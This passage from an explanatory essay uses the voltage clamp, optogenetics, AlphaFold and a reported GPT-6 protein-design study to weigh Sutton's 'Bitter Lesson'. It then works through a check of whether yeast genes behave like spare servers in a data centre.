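where *C* is the membrane's capacitance, *V* is its voltage and *I*ᵢₒₙ is the current that charged atoms carry through it. During a nerve impulse, both parts change at once and are hard to separate. The clamp uses an electronic amplifier in a feedback loop. It compares the voltage with a value the experimenter has chosen and supplies whatever current will remove the difference. With the voltage held steady, d*V*/d*t* is zero, so the current from the amplifier equals the current through the membrane.

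Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley then replaced most of the sodium in the seawater around a squid's nerve fibre and found that one component of the current disappeared or reversed. Their feedback amplifier came from electronics, but they needed knowledge of physiology to choose the squid's unusually thick nerve fibre and to suspect that sodium carried part of the current.

The light-controlled cells in the fly-compass experiments have a similar history. Biologists found that a protein from green algae responds to light by letting charged atoms into a cell. In 2005 a team that included Karl Deisseroth, a psychiatrist, and Edward Boyden, who had studied electrical engineering and physics, used the protein to make nerve cells fire in response to light. These tools work whether or not the brain resembles a circuit board. A neuroscientist can also test a tool on a cell whose behaviour is known before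 trusting it on a new one, which is harder to do with an analogy.

### Computing power and proteins

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became cheaper, general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, worked better. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

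Biology is a harder test than chess. A chess program can play itself millions of times and determine from the rules who won each game, but no program can yet calculate with certainty whether a new protein will work, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, and by 2020 biologists had been trying to predict that shape from the sequence for about 50 years. That year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the chain with a typical error of about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

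AlphaFold 2 depended on biologists' work. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. It also used alignments, which line up related proteins from many species so that matching positions can be compared. Suppose that position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch, because a change in one would spoil the fit until the other changed too. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

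Biologists also supplied the test, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, it has asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers can't leak into the training data and nobody can choose the easy cases afterwards.

But AlphaFold 2 did not need a simulation of how the chain moves as it folds, or expert rules about which sequences form spirals. Its designers did build in some geometry, such as the fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped much of this geometry and relied less on alignments, as Sutton would expect. Neither version explains how a protein folds into its shape, so biologists still have to study that.

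In November 2026 OpenAI reported a more direct test of Sutton's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. The company Onava then made and tested them. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the results:

| Task | Designs that bound their target |
|---|---|
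| New small proteins for five targets | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | 128 of 182 (70%) |
| Redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies | 179 of 272 (66%) |

The first task is the hardest, because the other two start from proteins that already bind. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, but on a partly different set of targets. In a computational test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent.

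This is better evidence for Sutton than AlphaFold 2 is, because GPT-6 was not built for biology. In the first task, however, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target and only one was for the hardest. It also notes that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, and that they may have memorised some of the computational tests. A protein that binds must also be specific, stable, active and safe to be useful as a drug.

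Sutton seems to be right that general methods can replace many models that experts design by hand, but these methods have not replaced the experts' data or tests. GPT-6.2 worked from target structures that biologists had measured, and it used knowledge of biology and chemistry learned in training. Both it and AlphaFold 2 worked on problems where biologists agreed on how to recognise a right answer. The enzyme model had millions of examples to learn from, but there was no equivalent of CASP to test its predictions for proteins whose functions nobody knew.

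### Checking a borrowed analogy

An outsider can test an analogy before asking a field to accept it. For example, an engineer might learn that biologists have deleted nearly all of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, one at a time, and that about 80 per cent of the deletions leave cells that still grow on rich laboratory food. A data centre also keeps running when one server fails, because a spare takes over, so the engineer might suggest that yeast has spare genes.

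The engineer should first list the matching parts, as in Hesse's columns. A gene corresponds to a server, and deleting the gene corresponds to the server failing. The spare server would have to correspond to another gene that can do the same job. Good candidates are duplicates, pairs of genes that arose when an ancestor of yeast copied part of its DNA. A data centre also has a way to detect the failure and switch to the spare, so the engineer has to say whether yeast does too.

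Next, the engineer should look for cases where the analogy is known to fail. A gene might seem unnecessary only because laboratory yeast grows in favourable conditions. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions, including many drugs, and found that 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one. Most of the genes that seemed unnecessary therefore have functions of their own.

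The analogy also has to predict something that a geneticist wouldn't already expect. Geneticists already expect that deleting a gene and its spare together will do more harm than the separate deletions would suggest, and they were testing for this long before there were data centres. If each deletion alone leaves growth at 98 per cent of normal, the separate effects would combine to leave about 96 per cent (0.98²). A much lower figure would suggest that each gene could make up for the loss of the other. A more distinctive prediction is that when one gene of a pair is missing, the cell will make more of the other's protein, as a data centre sends more work to its spare.

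The last check is to test the prediction on the field's own data. In 2010 Alexander DeLuna and colleagues measured the levels of 202 yeast proteins, each in cells that lacked the duplicate of that protein's gene. Only 22 of the proteins became more abundant. Nearly all of these belonged to pairs whose shared function the yeast needed to grow, and changing the yeast's food could make the increase appear or disappear. The engineer's analogy is therefore useful for a small group of genes, but wrong as a general account of why yeast survives so many gene deletions.
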